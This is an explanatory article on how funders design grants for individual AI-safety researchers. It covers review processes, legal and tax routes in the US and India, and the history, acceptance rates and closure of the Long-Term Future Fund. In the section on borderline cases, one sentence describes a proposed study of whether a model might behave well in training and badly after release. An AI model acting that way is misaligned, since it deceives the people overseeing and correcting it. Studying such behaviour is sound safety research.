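# Designing grants for individual researchers working on existential risk from advanced AI

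## Grants to individuals and the choices a funder has to make

Existential risk from advanced AI is the danger that AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction, or some other loss from which humanity could never recover. Much of the research meant to reduce it concerns alignment, which the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes as the question of how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. Funders who take the danger seriously support universities and research organisations. They also make individual grants, which pay for the research, study or living costs of a named person who need not belong to any organisation. A good deal of the work goes on outside universities, in small non-profits and among independent researchers, and a funder that paid only institutions would miss those people.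 Newcomers, such as an engineer or a lawyer who wants to move into the field, may need months to read, train and build a record, and employers will rarely pay for that time. Large funders find small grants costly to assess, which left room for specialised programmes. A former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund was among the first to make small grants to individuals, when others largely neglected them. The fund has since shut, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

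Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is among the largest funders of this work. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes how staff usually investigate a grant. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months on research and further conversations, which take around 20 hours of the grantee's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Senior staff then read a longer write-up and decide, often within a week or two. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, carries out legal checks and pays the grant. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and 76 days for universities outside the United States. Adding these stages together, an individual receives the money roughly two to four months after the investigation starts.

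Much of that effort stays the same however small the grant. If an hour of the applicant's time is worth $50, twenty hours cost $1,000, which is a tenth of a $10,000 grant and a thousandth of a $1 million one. The same applies to the investigator's salary. Information about individuals is also harder to find. In *Lightcone Commons*, which announces a new funding platform, Habryka (2026) observes that many of the most effective grants are small, that facts about grantees are scattered across the internet, and that applicants have every incentive to oversell themselves. At Coefficient Giving, certain senior staff can recommend grants from small pools of money without the standard approval. Most programmes for individuals are a more thorough version of this shortcut, and their designers have to make five choices.

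### Five design choices

Delays are harder on individuals than on institutions. A university can keep paying a researcher's salary while a committee deliberates, but someone living on savings or holding a job offer with a deadline cannot wait as long. The people with the best alternatives will be the first to give up. However, a faster decision leaves less time to call referees, read the applicant's earlier work and ask a specialist whether the idea is dangerous.

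When a funder accepts applications matters as much as how long it takes to review them. In a grant round, all applications share one deadline and the funder compares them before deciding. The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, uses rounds. Under its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), applications close at the end of each quarter and decisions follow within 8 to 12 weeks. A person who has an idea on 1 April and applies for the June deadline will therefore wait five to six months for an answer. With rolling applications, people apply at any time and the funder normally decides case by case. The answer can come sooner, but the evaluator (anyone who judges applications) can no longer compare all the rivals side by side. To decide on a promising application in March, the evaluator has to guess who will apply in October.

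Funders choosing evaluators have to trade knowledge against independence. In a small field, the people who can tell good work from bad have often worked with the applicant, or hope to. Outsiders have fewer ties but may miss what matters. Funders also have to decide how many evaluators to use. A committee catches one member's blind spots but can also reject a proposal that one member loves and the others merely tolerate. A single evaluator can back an unusual idea within days but has nobody to catch a mistake. The AI Security Institute used several stages of review for its Alignment Project, which was aimed largely at institutions. Its staff cut more than 800 applications to a shortlist of 101, helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets, and passed the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won funding. Few funders could justify that much work for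 a grant that covers one person's rent for three months.

Funders deciding how much reporting to require must weigh accountability against the researcher's freedom to change plans. A researcher with unconditional funding can quickly drop a failing line of work, but can also do no work. Coefficient Giving asks for no formal written reports by default, though the law often requires it or its partners to collect brief ones from individuals. Its investigators commonly check in every six months. Foresight Institute wants a report twice a year comparing progress with agreed milestones, and may pay for large multi-year projects in instalments that depend on meeting those milestones. Instalments limit how much the funder can lose, but they also give the grantee a reason to finish a plan that the research has already shown to be wrong.

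Career changes and exploratory work are hard to assess by the usual tests of merit. A career transition grant pays someone to study, explore or build a track record while moving into a new field, so a funder that requires a track record excludes the people the grant is meant for. Judging applicants on promise lets them in, but more grants fail, and the failures take a long time to recognise. Exploratory work, whose direction or output is not fixed when the grant begins, raises a similar problem even for experienced applicants. Under its 2025 rules, Foresight invites speculative, high-risk projects but favours teams with proven expertise and concrete milestones, and it holds proposals outside its listed research directions to a far higher standard. Such rules make it much easier to fund a plan that might fail than an applicant who does not yet have a plan.

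Disclosure of other funding means that grantees must tell the funder about other grants, pay or job offers. This helps prevent two funders from unknowingly paying for the same six months. But if each funder knows the other may pay, both can hold back, and an applicant whom both would have supported may get nothing. Applicants who expect honesty to cost them money will also be tempted to disclose as little as they can. Whether the information is worth these drawbacks depends on what the funder wants to learn from it.

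### What a grant changes, and who is left to apply

The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what the applicant does with it and what they would have done without it. Suppose a funder gives ten researchers $40,000 each and all ten finish their projects. If seven would have done the same work anyway, using savings or someone else's money, the funder has spent $400,000 for three additional projects. That is about $133,000 per additional project, compared with $40,000 per completed project.

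The higher figure is too pessimistic where another funder would have paid, because that funder still has its $40,000 and can support someone else. The loss then depends on how good the next project is. Career transitions complicate the calculation further, because a capable person who fails to get a grant may find a way into the field six months later, in which case the grant would only have sped up their entry by six months. A funder can't observe the seven in the example directly. It has to infer the number from applicants' savings, job offers and other applications, which is easier when applicants disclose them.

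Adverse selection is the tendency of a fund to receive applications that better-informed funders have already refused. Suppose there are 100 projects, 80 good and 20 bad. A well-informed funder goes first and supports 72 of the good ones and 2 of the bad, leaving 8 good and 18 bad. A second funder, working only from the written applications, approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. About 90% of its approvals would have been good if it had chosen from the original 100, but only about 51% are good when it chooses from the remaining 26. The second funder judges applications as accurately as before and may not know that the pool has changed.

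Writing as a volunteer and occasional contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund, Linch (2023) warned in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that when a fairly well-known project lacks money, other grantmakers sometimes have a reason for not funding it. But the post also lists benefits of having several funders: access to different networks, competition on speed and quality, and less fear of criticising a body that controls everyone's income. How much a funder should worry about adverse selection depends on the damage a bad grant can do. An approval list that is half bad may be perfectly acceptable if the bad grants waste only the funder's money and one rare success makes up for dozens of failures, but not if the bad projects do harm.

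Asking applicants who else has turned them down is an obvious but imperfect remedy. A refusal may mean that the other fund found a serious flaw, or just that it had run out of money or the topic fell outside its remit. If funders treat every refusal as a judgment on the project's merit, one evaluator's mistake can lead the others to reject it too.

### How money can lawfully reach a person

Legal rules determine some of the five choices for the funder. In the United States, these rules depend largely on the type of organization making the grant.

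Public charities, which draw their support from many sources, have the simplest route to funding individuals. Under the US Internal Revenue Service's *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956), charitable organisations may pay individuals if the payments further the organisation's charitable purposes. They do not need advance approval under the ruling, but they should keep records of each recipient's name and address, the amount and purpose of the payment, how they chose the recipient, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's officers, trustees or major donors. Candid's *The Fine Print*, a guide for funders, confirms that community foundations, which are public charities, have more latitude in funding individuals than private foundations do, although many of the same principles apply.

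A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company, and US law regulates its grants to individuals more strictly. The stricter rules date from the tax reform of 1969. A Senate committee report from that year, quoted in an IRS text, called private foundations stewards of public trusts and described penalties for paying individuals not chosen in open competition or on some other objective basis.

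The resulting rule sits in section 4945 of the tax code. A foundation that makes a grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes owes an excise tax on it unless the grant meets the conditions in IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*:

- The foundation selects grantees on an objective and non-discriminatory basis, from a group broad enough to count as a charitable class, and the selectors do not stand to benefit privately from their choice.
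- The IRS has approved the selection procedure in advance, normally on an application using Form 8940.
- The money is a scholarship or fellowship for study at an educational institution, or a prize, or it serves to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or similar product, or improve a skill or talent.

Independent research fits the wording about reports and objectives, and a career transition grant fits the wording about skills. Once approved, a private foundation that pays individuals directly must also supervise its grants. According to the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants*, it must obtain a progress report at least once a year and investigate when a report fails to arrive or the money seems to have been misused. It must also keep records of how it assessed each candidate, so a trustee cannot fund a friend on instinct alone.

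The approval requirement slows grants less than it appears to, because the IRS approves a foundation's whole system of standards and follow-up. One approval also covers later programmes whose procedures do not differ materially, so the delay comes before the first grant rather than with each application. One foundation executive complained to Candid that the hard part is knowing what "differ materially" means. A foundation may not have to wait for a reply before it starts paying grants. In a 1981 case summarised by the IRS, a foundation heard nothing for 45 days, treated its procedures as approved and began paying, and the IRS later rejected them. The remaining instalments of fixed grants it had already awarded were not taxed, but renewals were. The system is in regular use. MSSU's *Foundation's Educational Grant Procedures Approved* (2026) reproduces an approval letter from December 2025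 that became public the following March.

People without charitable status can receive funding through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money on behalf of a person or project. The IRS does not treat a foundation's payment to such a charity as a grant to an individual, even if the foundation has reason to believe that particular people will benefit, provided that the foundation does not earmark the money for a named person and the charity makes the selection completely independently. This arrangement suits a foundation that is willing to let the charity choose the evaluator, but does not help one that has already picked its researcher. For payments to certain kinds of organisation, the foundation also has what the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* calls expenditure responsibility, which requires it to see that the recipient spends the money as agreed, collect full reports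 and account for the grant to the IRS.

The remaining route is a contract, under which a company pays the person for work as it would pay any supplier. Habryka describes a platform that offers both routes. A non-profit handles charitable donations, with fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, while a limited liability company signs contracts with recipients outside the charitable system. Some of the platform's funders can make only charitable grants, so only the others can fund contracts. Private foundations can pay fees too, and the IRS does not ordinarily count fees as grants when they go to consultants who help a foundation plan or evaluate its own programmes. That exception is for advice to the foundation, so it would not cover a year of self-directed research. A contract also has to describe what the money buys, which is awkward when the work is exploratory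 and nobody knows yet what it will produce.

### Tax and national borders

A grant that a funder may lawfully make can still be taxable to the recipient. US law excludes scholarships from taxable income only under section 117(a), which covers qualified scholarships for people studying for a degree at an educational institution. An independent researcher, or an engineer spending six months on self-study, is not a degree candidate and cannot use this exclusion. IRS Publication 515, in a 2021 passage reproduced on the unofficial page *Scholarships and Awards*, also treats a grant as wages if the recipient must perform services to get it, whatever the payer calls it.

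Grant budgets have to allow for tax. If a grantee needs $40,000 to live on and pays tax at an illustrative 25%, the grant must be about $53,300. A $40,000 grant would leave them with $30,000. Foresight Institute leaves tax to grantees, noting that it differs between jurisdictions and recommending professional advice. That advice is another fixed cost for a newcomer on a small grant.

Payments abroad are also subject to the law of the recipient's country. Habryka lists India and Russia as countries to which sending money has proved "approximately impossible". In India, *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (India Code, 2010; version in force on 1 July 2026) applies to individuals as well as associations, and any transfer of currency from a foreign source can count as a foreign contribution. Anyone with "a definite cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme"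 must register with the central government, or obtain its prior permission, before accepting a foreign contribution. The government ordinarily decides on applications within 90 days.

Neither registration nor prior permission suits an individual researcher well. Press Information Bureau's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), a government explainer from July 2026, describes registration as available to organisations that have operated for at least three years, and prior permission for a defined project as the alternative. The Home Ministry's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on FCRA* (2022) assumes that even an applicant for prior permission is an association with a letter from its donor committing a specific sum. The Act does allow individuals to apply, but they must be unlikely to use the money "for personal gains", a condition that may be hard to meet if the grant pays the researcher's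 rent. Successful applicants must receive the money through a designated account at a State Bank of India branch in New Delhi.

An Indian fiscal sponsor would not help, because money from abroad remains a foreign contribution when it changes hands, and since September 2020 a registered recipient has not been allowed to transfer it to anyone else. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to pick their activities from a list of 105 permitted purposes and name the states where they will work (Sriram, *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*, 2026). An amendment Bill on the assets of organisations that lose their registration was still before a joint parliamentary committee in early December, according to *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

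Individuals may be able to accept foreign money in two ways, both of which depend on the form of the payment. The first is as a stipend. Section 4 of the Act lets even people whom it otherwise bars from foreign money, such as judges and legislators, accept a scholarship, stipend or similar payment. The ministry's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on FCRA* concludes from this that ordinary individuals may accept such payments without permission. It is unclear how broadly this applies. In an example from ICNL, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an American who sends a friend in India $1,000 to help teach mathematics to slum dwellers has made a foreign contribution that requires registration. A grant for self-study looks more like a stipend, while a grant to run a course looks more like the teaching in ICNL's example. A grant for independent research that also covers living costs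 could be treated either way.

The other option is to pay the researcher a fee for services. The Act excludes payment for services that a person renders in the ordinary course of business, and the ministry confirms that earnings from foreign clients do not count as foreign contributions. A reader in India asked Habryka whether a research contract through the platform's company would work. Habryka answered that most of the difficult experience had come from making grants, that paying people for services might be a lot easier, and that the platform would consider loosening its restrictions. So "approximately impossible" probably overstates the barrier for an established researcher who already invoices clients abroad. The "ordinary course" exclusion is much less helpful to people who have never sold research before, and that includes most applicants for career transition grants.

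## The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, set aside £500,000 for EA Grants, an experiment in making small grants to individuals. The staff kept the application form short because they thought a proposal of several pages would take applicants too long for a small, speculative grant. They knew that a short form would disadvantage projects that are hard to describe briefly, and they asked for more information when they had too little to judge an application.

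Staff rejected 413 of the 722 applicants after a first look. They scored the rest on track record, values and plans without seeing names, interviewed 63 people, mostly in three ten-minute conversations, and chose 22. The work took about 740 hours, with another 100 expected, so the programme gave away about £600 per hour of staff time. Staff estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave away roughly £20,000 per hour. Setting up the system took many of the programme's 840 hours, but the total still comes to about 38 hours per grant. The short form saved time mainly for the applicants. Staff also estimated that only about a quarter of the projects would not have happened at all without the money. The other grantees would have looked for funding elsewhere, taken paid work or gone into debt, and given their projects less time.

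The Long-Term Future Fund started in the same year and lasted until 2026. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000 each. In its first two rounds, most of the money went to established organisations rather than individuals (Sempere, 2021, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*). A new team took over in 2018 and made more speculative grants, some of which readers criticised harshly. In the early 2019 round, the fund listed 20 of its 23 grants under a person's name. One grant paid $28,000 for copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific reasoning, to be given as prizes to young mathematicians.

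### How evaluators reached a decision

Most of the fund's evaluators, called fund managers, had other jobs. In December 2020 there were five, all volunteers, according to *Long Term Future Fund ask us anything*. Two had joined that year to strengthen the fund's knowledge of AI safety: Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in the field, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts. Each first completed a trial lasting one grant round (*Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants*). Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, later explained such appointments in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The fund wanted to rely on people who spend most of their time on the kind of work it funds, including research, policy and running organisations, and a minority of it making grants.

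One evaluator led the review of each application, reading it in detail and often interviewing the applicant or sending questions. The evaluator might also read the applicant's earlier work, call referees or consult an outside expert. The evaluator then wrote a short assessment and gave a score. A score of zero meant a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm. Evaluators used the bottom of the scale differently. One who weakly suspected harm would still give a low positive score, so that a more confident colleague could outvote it. Another would give a negative score and offer to withdraw it if others felt strongly. The same doubt could therefore lower a project's total score by different amounts, depending on which evaluator held it.

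Evaluators rarely put numbers on a project's expected effect. Parikh guessed that they did so for 5% to 20% of grants. Linchuan Zhang, an evaluator who writes as Linch, more often compared an application with a break-even grant, one only just worth making. Zhang would ask whether several grants like the one requested would do more good than the break-even grants the same money could fund, choosing the amount so that both numbers of grants were whole. For example, if a break-even grant costs $20,000 and the application asks for $50,000, the comparison is between two such projects and five break-even ones. With this method, the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how much any project reduces the risk of extinction, which nobody can do with much confidence. But the method requires a stable idea of the break-even grant, and the fund's idea of it changed a good deal with its bank balance.

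When evaluators disagreed, they voted. In *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a request for $99,330 from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a small non-profit that maintains websites for people new to AI safety. The evaluator in charge strongly supported it, but two others who studied it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. They thought the group was working on too many projects at once, and worried that newcomers would think less of the field if they met it through mediocre websites. The grant passed. The fund generally leaned towards funding a project when one evaluator was very excited and the others were neutral, on the theory that this would find more of the rare big successes than funding projects that evaluators mildly agreed on. But the worry about newcomers concerned possible harm, which an enthusiast may be the wrong person to judge.

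Evaluators also had to decide how much to pay researchers. Oliver Habryka's rule of thumb was 30% below industry pay, so a grantee who could earn $200,000 at a company would receive about $140,000. Much lower pay would send talented people into industry, while full industry pay with little supervision would attract applicants who mostly wanted an easy income. A reader objected that grants should be compared with academic salaries because most grantees did academic work. Someone replied that professors also get prestige and tenure, which a fund cannot offer.

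### From rounds to rolling applications and back

Until 2021 the fund ran three grant rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and pushed for rolling applications. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reported the switch. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal argued that rolling applications brought in projects other funders never saw, because those funders either had deadlines or supported a narrower range of work. If she was right, the change also increased the fund's counterfactual effect, because many of those applicants had no one else to ask.

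Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, while the evaluators were still part-time. Bergal estimates that they worked three to ten hours a week, and possibly less by the end. In mid-2023 the fund had nine evaluators, counting temporary ones, and received about 90 applications a month. If all nine worked those hours, they had between 1.3 and 4.3 hours for each application, including interviews, write-ups and correspondence.

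Bergal said that rolling applications made the shortage worse. When the fund worked in rounds, evaluators with other jobs could set aside a few busy weeks. With rolling applications, each one had its own deadline and the work never stopped. Nobody formally managed the evaluators, so the chair could not count on their time. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field, collapsed in late 2022. More people then applied to the fund, and each decision mattered more. By 2023 a single evaluator examined most applications, with Bergal as the second reviewer, and she had become the bottleneck. She recalled that the culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

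The fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over a longer period was 54 days, raised by a small number of applicants who waited very long. Both figures presumably leave out people who were still waiting. One person applied at the end of April 2023, emailed twice over the next four months, and heard nothing until they complained in public. The fund was short of money that summer, with less than $1 million in reserve and about $1 million going out each month. It had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it wanted to make, and at least some of the people affected did not know.

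The fund's website meanwhile promised an answer within eight weeks and typically four. A critic called the malfunction severe and wanted the site to show how long answers really took. Parikh agreed that the fund should set accurate expectations but denied that it was slower than its peers, and an experienced fundraiser guessed that two months was faster than 80% of foundations. That comparison is of limited use to individual applicants, who had planned around the promised eight weeks, whereas an organisation can plan around a foundation it knows is slow. Reminders would not have helped much, because the fund already sent its evaluators automatic ones. Zhang thought the trouble was partly cultural, because evaluators who have ignored one deadline find the next easier to ignore.

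In 2025 the fund went back to rounds as a trial. Anyone who applied by 15 February would have an answer by 31 March and, in most cases, the money by the end of April. The person who announced the trial hoped that rounds would let the fund reset its standard after a year of changes in other funders' giving, show donors more clearly what their money achieved, and give applicants a date they could rely on. The 44 days between deadline and decision were longer than the old median wait, so the typical applicant would wait longer but know when to expect an answer. Anyone who missed the deadline had to wait a few months for the next round. Urgent cases could take a fast track, but the fund expected to hold them to a substantially higher standard. This protects evaluators from too many supposedly urgent requests, but it also lowers the odds for applicants with real deadlines, such as an expiring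 job offer, who are the main reason to have a fast track.

### Acceptance rates and the cases near the line

The fund published several acceptance rates, but they count different things, so comparing them takes some care. A desk rejection is a refusal without a full review.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Accepted | Accepted, leaving out desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | not given |
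| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | not given |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | not given | 327 | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% | 23.7% |

The first two rows come from Bergal's figures, and the percentages are calculated from them. The third row comes from Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, in *April 2023*. The last comes from Zhang and colleagues, who add that the fund had paid out 141 of the 159 grants.

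The second and third rows cover much the same period but differ by seven percentage points, most likely because the 37.4% leaves out applications the fund had not yet answered. The fund received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and about 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the sixteen months. The 327 grants are about 28% of that total.

Desk rejections do not explain the fall to 19.3%, though, because the share accepted also dropped among applications that received a full review, from half to under a quarter. The fund had raised its standard at the end of 2022, when money became scarce. Under the new standard, by its own scores, it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. It raised the standard several more times until about September 2023, then lowered it as donations came in. A refusal in the autumn of 2023 might therefore reflect the fund's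 finances more than the project's merit.

The fund also published disguised versions of cases that had come close to its threshold. In one, a person with a full-time job in industry asked for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing small components of a language model with readable Python programs and measuring how much this hurt the model's performance. In another, a researcher wanted $60,000 for six months to study whether a model could tell past from future, and whether it might use that to behave well in training and badly after release. Since both were close to the threshold, by the logic of the break-even comparison evaluators must have thought the second project worth roughly ten times as much as the first. That may have been reasonable, since six months of full-time work allows far more than a few weekends. But the weekend researcher already had a salary and might have done some of the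 work as a hobby, so the $6,000 may have made less difference than it seemed to.

In a third case, a legal scholar needed $25,000 to finish a book on the law of catastrophic risk after other funders had paid for the earlier parts. The evaluator's estimate depends almost entirely on whether the book would otherwise go unfinished or just come out later.

In late 2023 the fund turned down a $25,000 application to continue research on a chess-playing language model, though it described the application as one of the most promising it had recently refused. The applicant hoped to make the model play less aggressively, as practice in getting models to follow high-level priorities. By the following spring the fund had lowered its standard, and Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the list of refused applications that included this one as grants the fund would now narrowly accept. A reader of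 a later list asked whether applicants just below the standard could meet it by asking for 10% to 25% less. If the evaluators compared benefit with cost as Zhang described, a smaller budget should often have been enough, provided that the applicant could do nearly the same work. Funders would lose fewer good projects if they offered applicants a smaller grant before refusing them.

### Career changes, open-ended research and other people's money

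The fund was generous to people changing careers, and it checked small requests lightly. Evan Hubinger, an evaluator, wrote that he generally favoured applications from people who cared about AI safety and wanted to learn machine learning. He supported $27,645 for a software engineer's master's degree at Cambridge. The engineer did not yet know much about the field, Hubinger noted, but he saw no strongly negative signs. Bergal approved $1,571 for a summer school on science diplomacy, relying largely on the applicant's judgement that it would be useful because the sum was so small. Hubinger called a $100,000 grant quite marginal. It was for an employee of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory who wanted to work half-time while doing a doctorate, and he recommended it because the laboratory required a doctorate of anyone leading an AI safety project there. All three cases appear in *July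 2021*.

For a while, the fund also gave experienced researchers with open-ended plans the benefit of the doubt. Joe Collman received $35,000 in 2021, his third grant for independent research on alignment. Gleave found valuable ideas in his work but little finished output, and would normally have wanted a clear record after several years of funding. He recommended the grant because high-risk research can take a long time to pay off, but said he would give concrete results more weight next time. Funding researchers for a limited period and becoming stricter at each renewal gives them more freedom than tying instalments to milestones, because they can change their plans between renewals. However, they risk losing their income every six or twelve months.

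Grantees had few conditions to meet. In 2019 Habryka said the only restrictions on the grants he wrote up were that grantees spend the money on the project in some way and obey the law. From 2021 the fund no longer required each grant to be described publicly. Bergal thought this attracted better applicants, some of whom wanted to keep their funding source private, and she preferred making more good grants to explaining them. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money went to grants the fund did not report publicly. Zhang later grew more sceptical of the option. It existed mainly for people with sensitive personal reasons or dangerous research topics, and Zhang suspected that some grantees used it just because having a public funding source can be annoying. At least one other evaluator disagreed.

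The fund often made smaller grants because applicants disclosed other funding. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked for $257,000 to set up as a non-profit, and the fund paid $177,000 because another funder had covered the rest. An anonymous biosecurity researcher applied for a year's stipend, found most of the money elsewhere while the fund was still deliberating, and then asked only for the remaining $17,000. The fund would have overpaid if the researcher had not mentioned the other grant. Because that grant had already come through, the researcher lost little by disclosing it.

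### What became of the grantees

Sempere carried out the most systematic public review. He reviewed the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds so that every grantee would have had at least two years to produce something, and left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. For the other 23, he searched Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, and compared what he found with what one might have hoped for at the start. He kept the searches short to get most of the value with a fraction of the effort.

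| How the project turned out | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 6 of 23 |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 5 of 23 |
| Fell short of what was hoped | $80,000 | 3 of 23 |
| Failed | $110,000 | 3 of 23 |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 6 of 23 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30% to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might also mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. His own table looks a little better, with 48% of the grants and 41% of the money in the top two rows. The largest uncertainty is in the six grants in the bottom row. The success rate by number of grants is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere had at first assumed that grantees with no trace of their work online had produced nothing. After following up with some of them, he learned that several had produced work that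 was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published two of his assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected but noted that views matter only if they lead to researchers, donors or some wider change, and he could not measure whether they had. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, so not all the credit belongs to the fund. The other grant gave Vyacheslav Matyuhin $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin said the money kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere, who does not read Russian, judged this grant as successful as expected.

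The most useful finding in the review is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. This suggests funding people after they have shown what they can do in unpaid work. Sempere recognized that this would exclude people who cannot afford to work unpaid. The review also cannot show what the grants changed, because it includes nobody whom the fund refused. Comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed the threshold would give a better indication, and the fund had the names of those applicants.

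There is even less evidence on grants for study. In 2023 a reader who wanted to know how often to recommend this route to others asked what share of these grantees were doing useful work in the field several years later. Parikh had no public figures, but some light internal checks had suggested that the grants often sped up grantees' progress. The fund was trying to arrange proper reviews with outside groups to reduce bias.

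Even successful research can be hard to judge. The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and Smith's team then published work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang, who admits to not being an expert, ranked this line of research among the year's most meaningful advances in AI safety. But a senior researcher who saw a draft objected that the AI company Anthropic had published similar, much more valuable work at about the same time, and that the independent results were inconclusive. If the objection is right, the grant paid for good research that changed little. Zhang found the objection plausible but could not settle it.

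### Why the fund closed

Parikh announced the closure in August 2026, speaking for himself rather than for all the evaluators. When the fund began, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 other funders had large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, so closing the fund would leave a smaller gap than it once would have. The evaluators also had other work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Habryka's new platform.

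The law and the host charity's caution also played a part. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh were among the most awkward, including payments to individuals and companies, and work close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the Centre for Effective Altruism to legal and reputational risk. Over the years, Parikh noticed that this was affecting which grants seemed worth considering at all. Most of the fund's grants caused no such trouble, and Parikh calls the charity's caution reasonable. Still, a funder that wants to back unusual people should find out how much risk its host will tolerate before hiring anyone to look for them.

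Parikh decided against giving the fund's name to a new team because the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people. A new team using the name would have inherited a reputation it had not earned. By the same argument, donors should probably hesitate to treat any fund's past results as evidence about its future once its evaluators have changed.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. About $0.9 million, a quarter of it, went to start a successor at the same charity. The old evaluators kept control of the other $2.8 million, for applicants who were already waiting and for projects on Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons. Parikh and Habryka both planned to take part in the platform's first round, which has since been decided. The platform waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader approved of the waiver but pointed out that the more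 important conflict remained, because in a small field much of the money would go to friends and former colleagues of the people deciding. Applicants with open requests did not have to start again if they had let the fund share their forms with other funders.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, launched on 11 August 2026, according to the EA Forum topic page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). It supports individuals, new organisations and new projects at existing organisations, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. People can apply at any time and don't need an introduction.

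The largest change is in who decides on grants. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grant programme at another foundation, works on the fund full-time and was hiring a second person to spend more than 80% of the job on grants. Someone else would run operations across all the funds at EA Funds, the part of the charity that houses them. This matches Bergal's explanation of the delays at the old fund. Lundin has made fast and reliable answers a priority because some opportunities disappear while applicants wait, and because people who cannot get funding in time choose something safer, such as a doctorate or a secure job. But he declined to promise a response within a set number of days until the fund could meet that target, and warned that the first months would be slow. That was sensible after what happened with the eight-week promise, but it means applicants with deadlines do not yet know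 when to expect an answer.

Lundin instead asked people to judge the fund by its public reports, which were to be quarterly at first and include response times, totals by subject and size, and explanations of selected grants. Grants that need privacy will be left out of the public database but counted in the totals. The first report was due before the end of 2026 and does not seem to have appeared by early December, so there is no evidence yet on whether full-time staff have made decisions faster. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, is similarly cautious. It assessed the old fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it, but its *Effective Altruism Funds* does not extend that judgement to the new fund, which has new staff and a somewhat different remit.

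### Full-time evaluators and the limits on spending

Parikh has doubts about the new fund's model. Parikh thinks full-time evaluators handle large numbers of small grants well but spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. They seldom have deep knowledge of any area unless they spent years in it beforehand, so they find it hard to back an overlooked idea with conviction. Past commitments also make them slow to change course when the field changes.

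A former evaluator drew the opposite lesson from the same fund. Part-time evaluators had a lot of power and very little time, so they relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant. That made it easy to fund people already inside the movement, while strangers with good ideas were much less likely to be funded. The evaluators also tended to prefer individuals, because new organisations with large budgets took longest to assess. If this is right, the old fund's reputation for supporting individuals came partly from its evaluators' lack of time.

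Hiring less experienced evaluators adds hours but may not save senior evaluators' time. Bergal found that evaluators she trusted less would reject a project she thought excellent or miss a serious flaw. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she ended up reading the full applications herself. One commenter suggested training junior evaluators to spot possible harm and pass only the risky applications to senior evaluators. Parikh answered that quite a few grants look marginal to some evaluators but harmful to more experienced ones. A junior evaluator who doesn't see the harm won't pass the application on. Even so, the fund's experiments left Parikh keener to create junior posts than to hire more people who only just met its standard for full evaluators.

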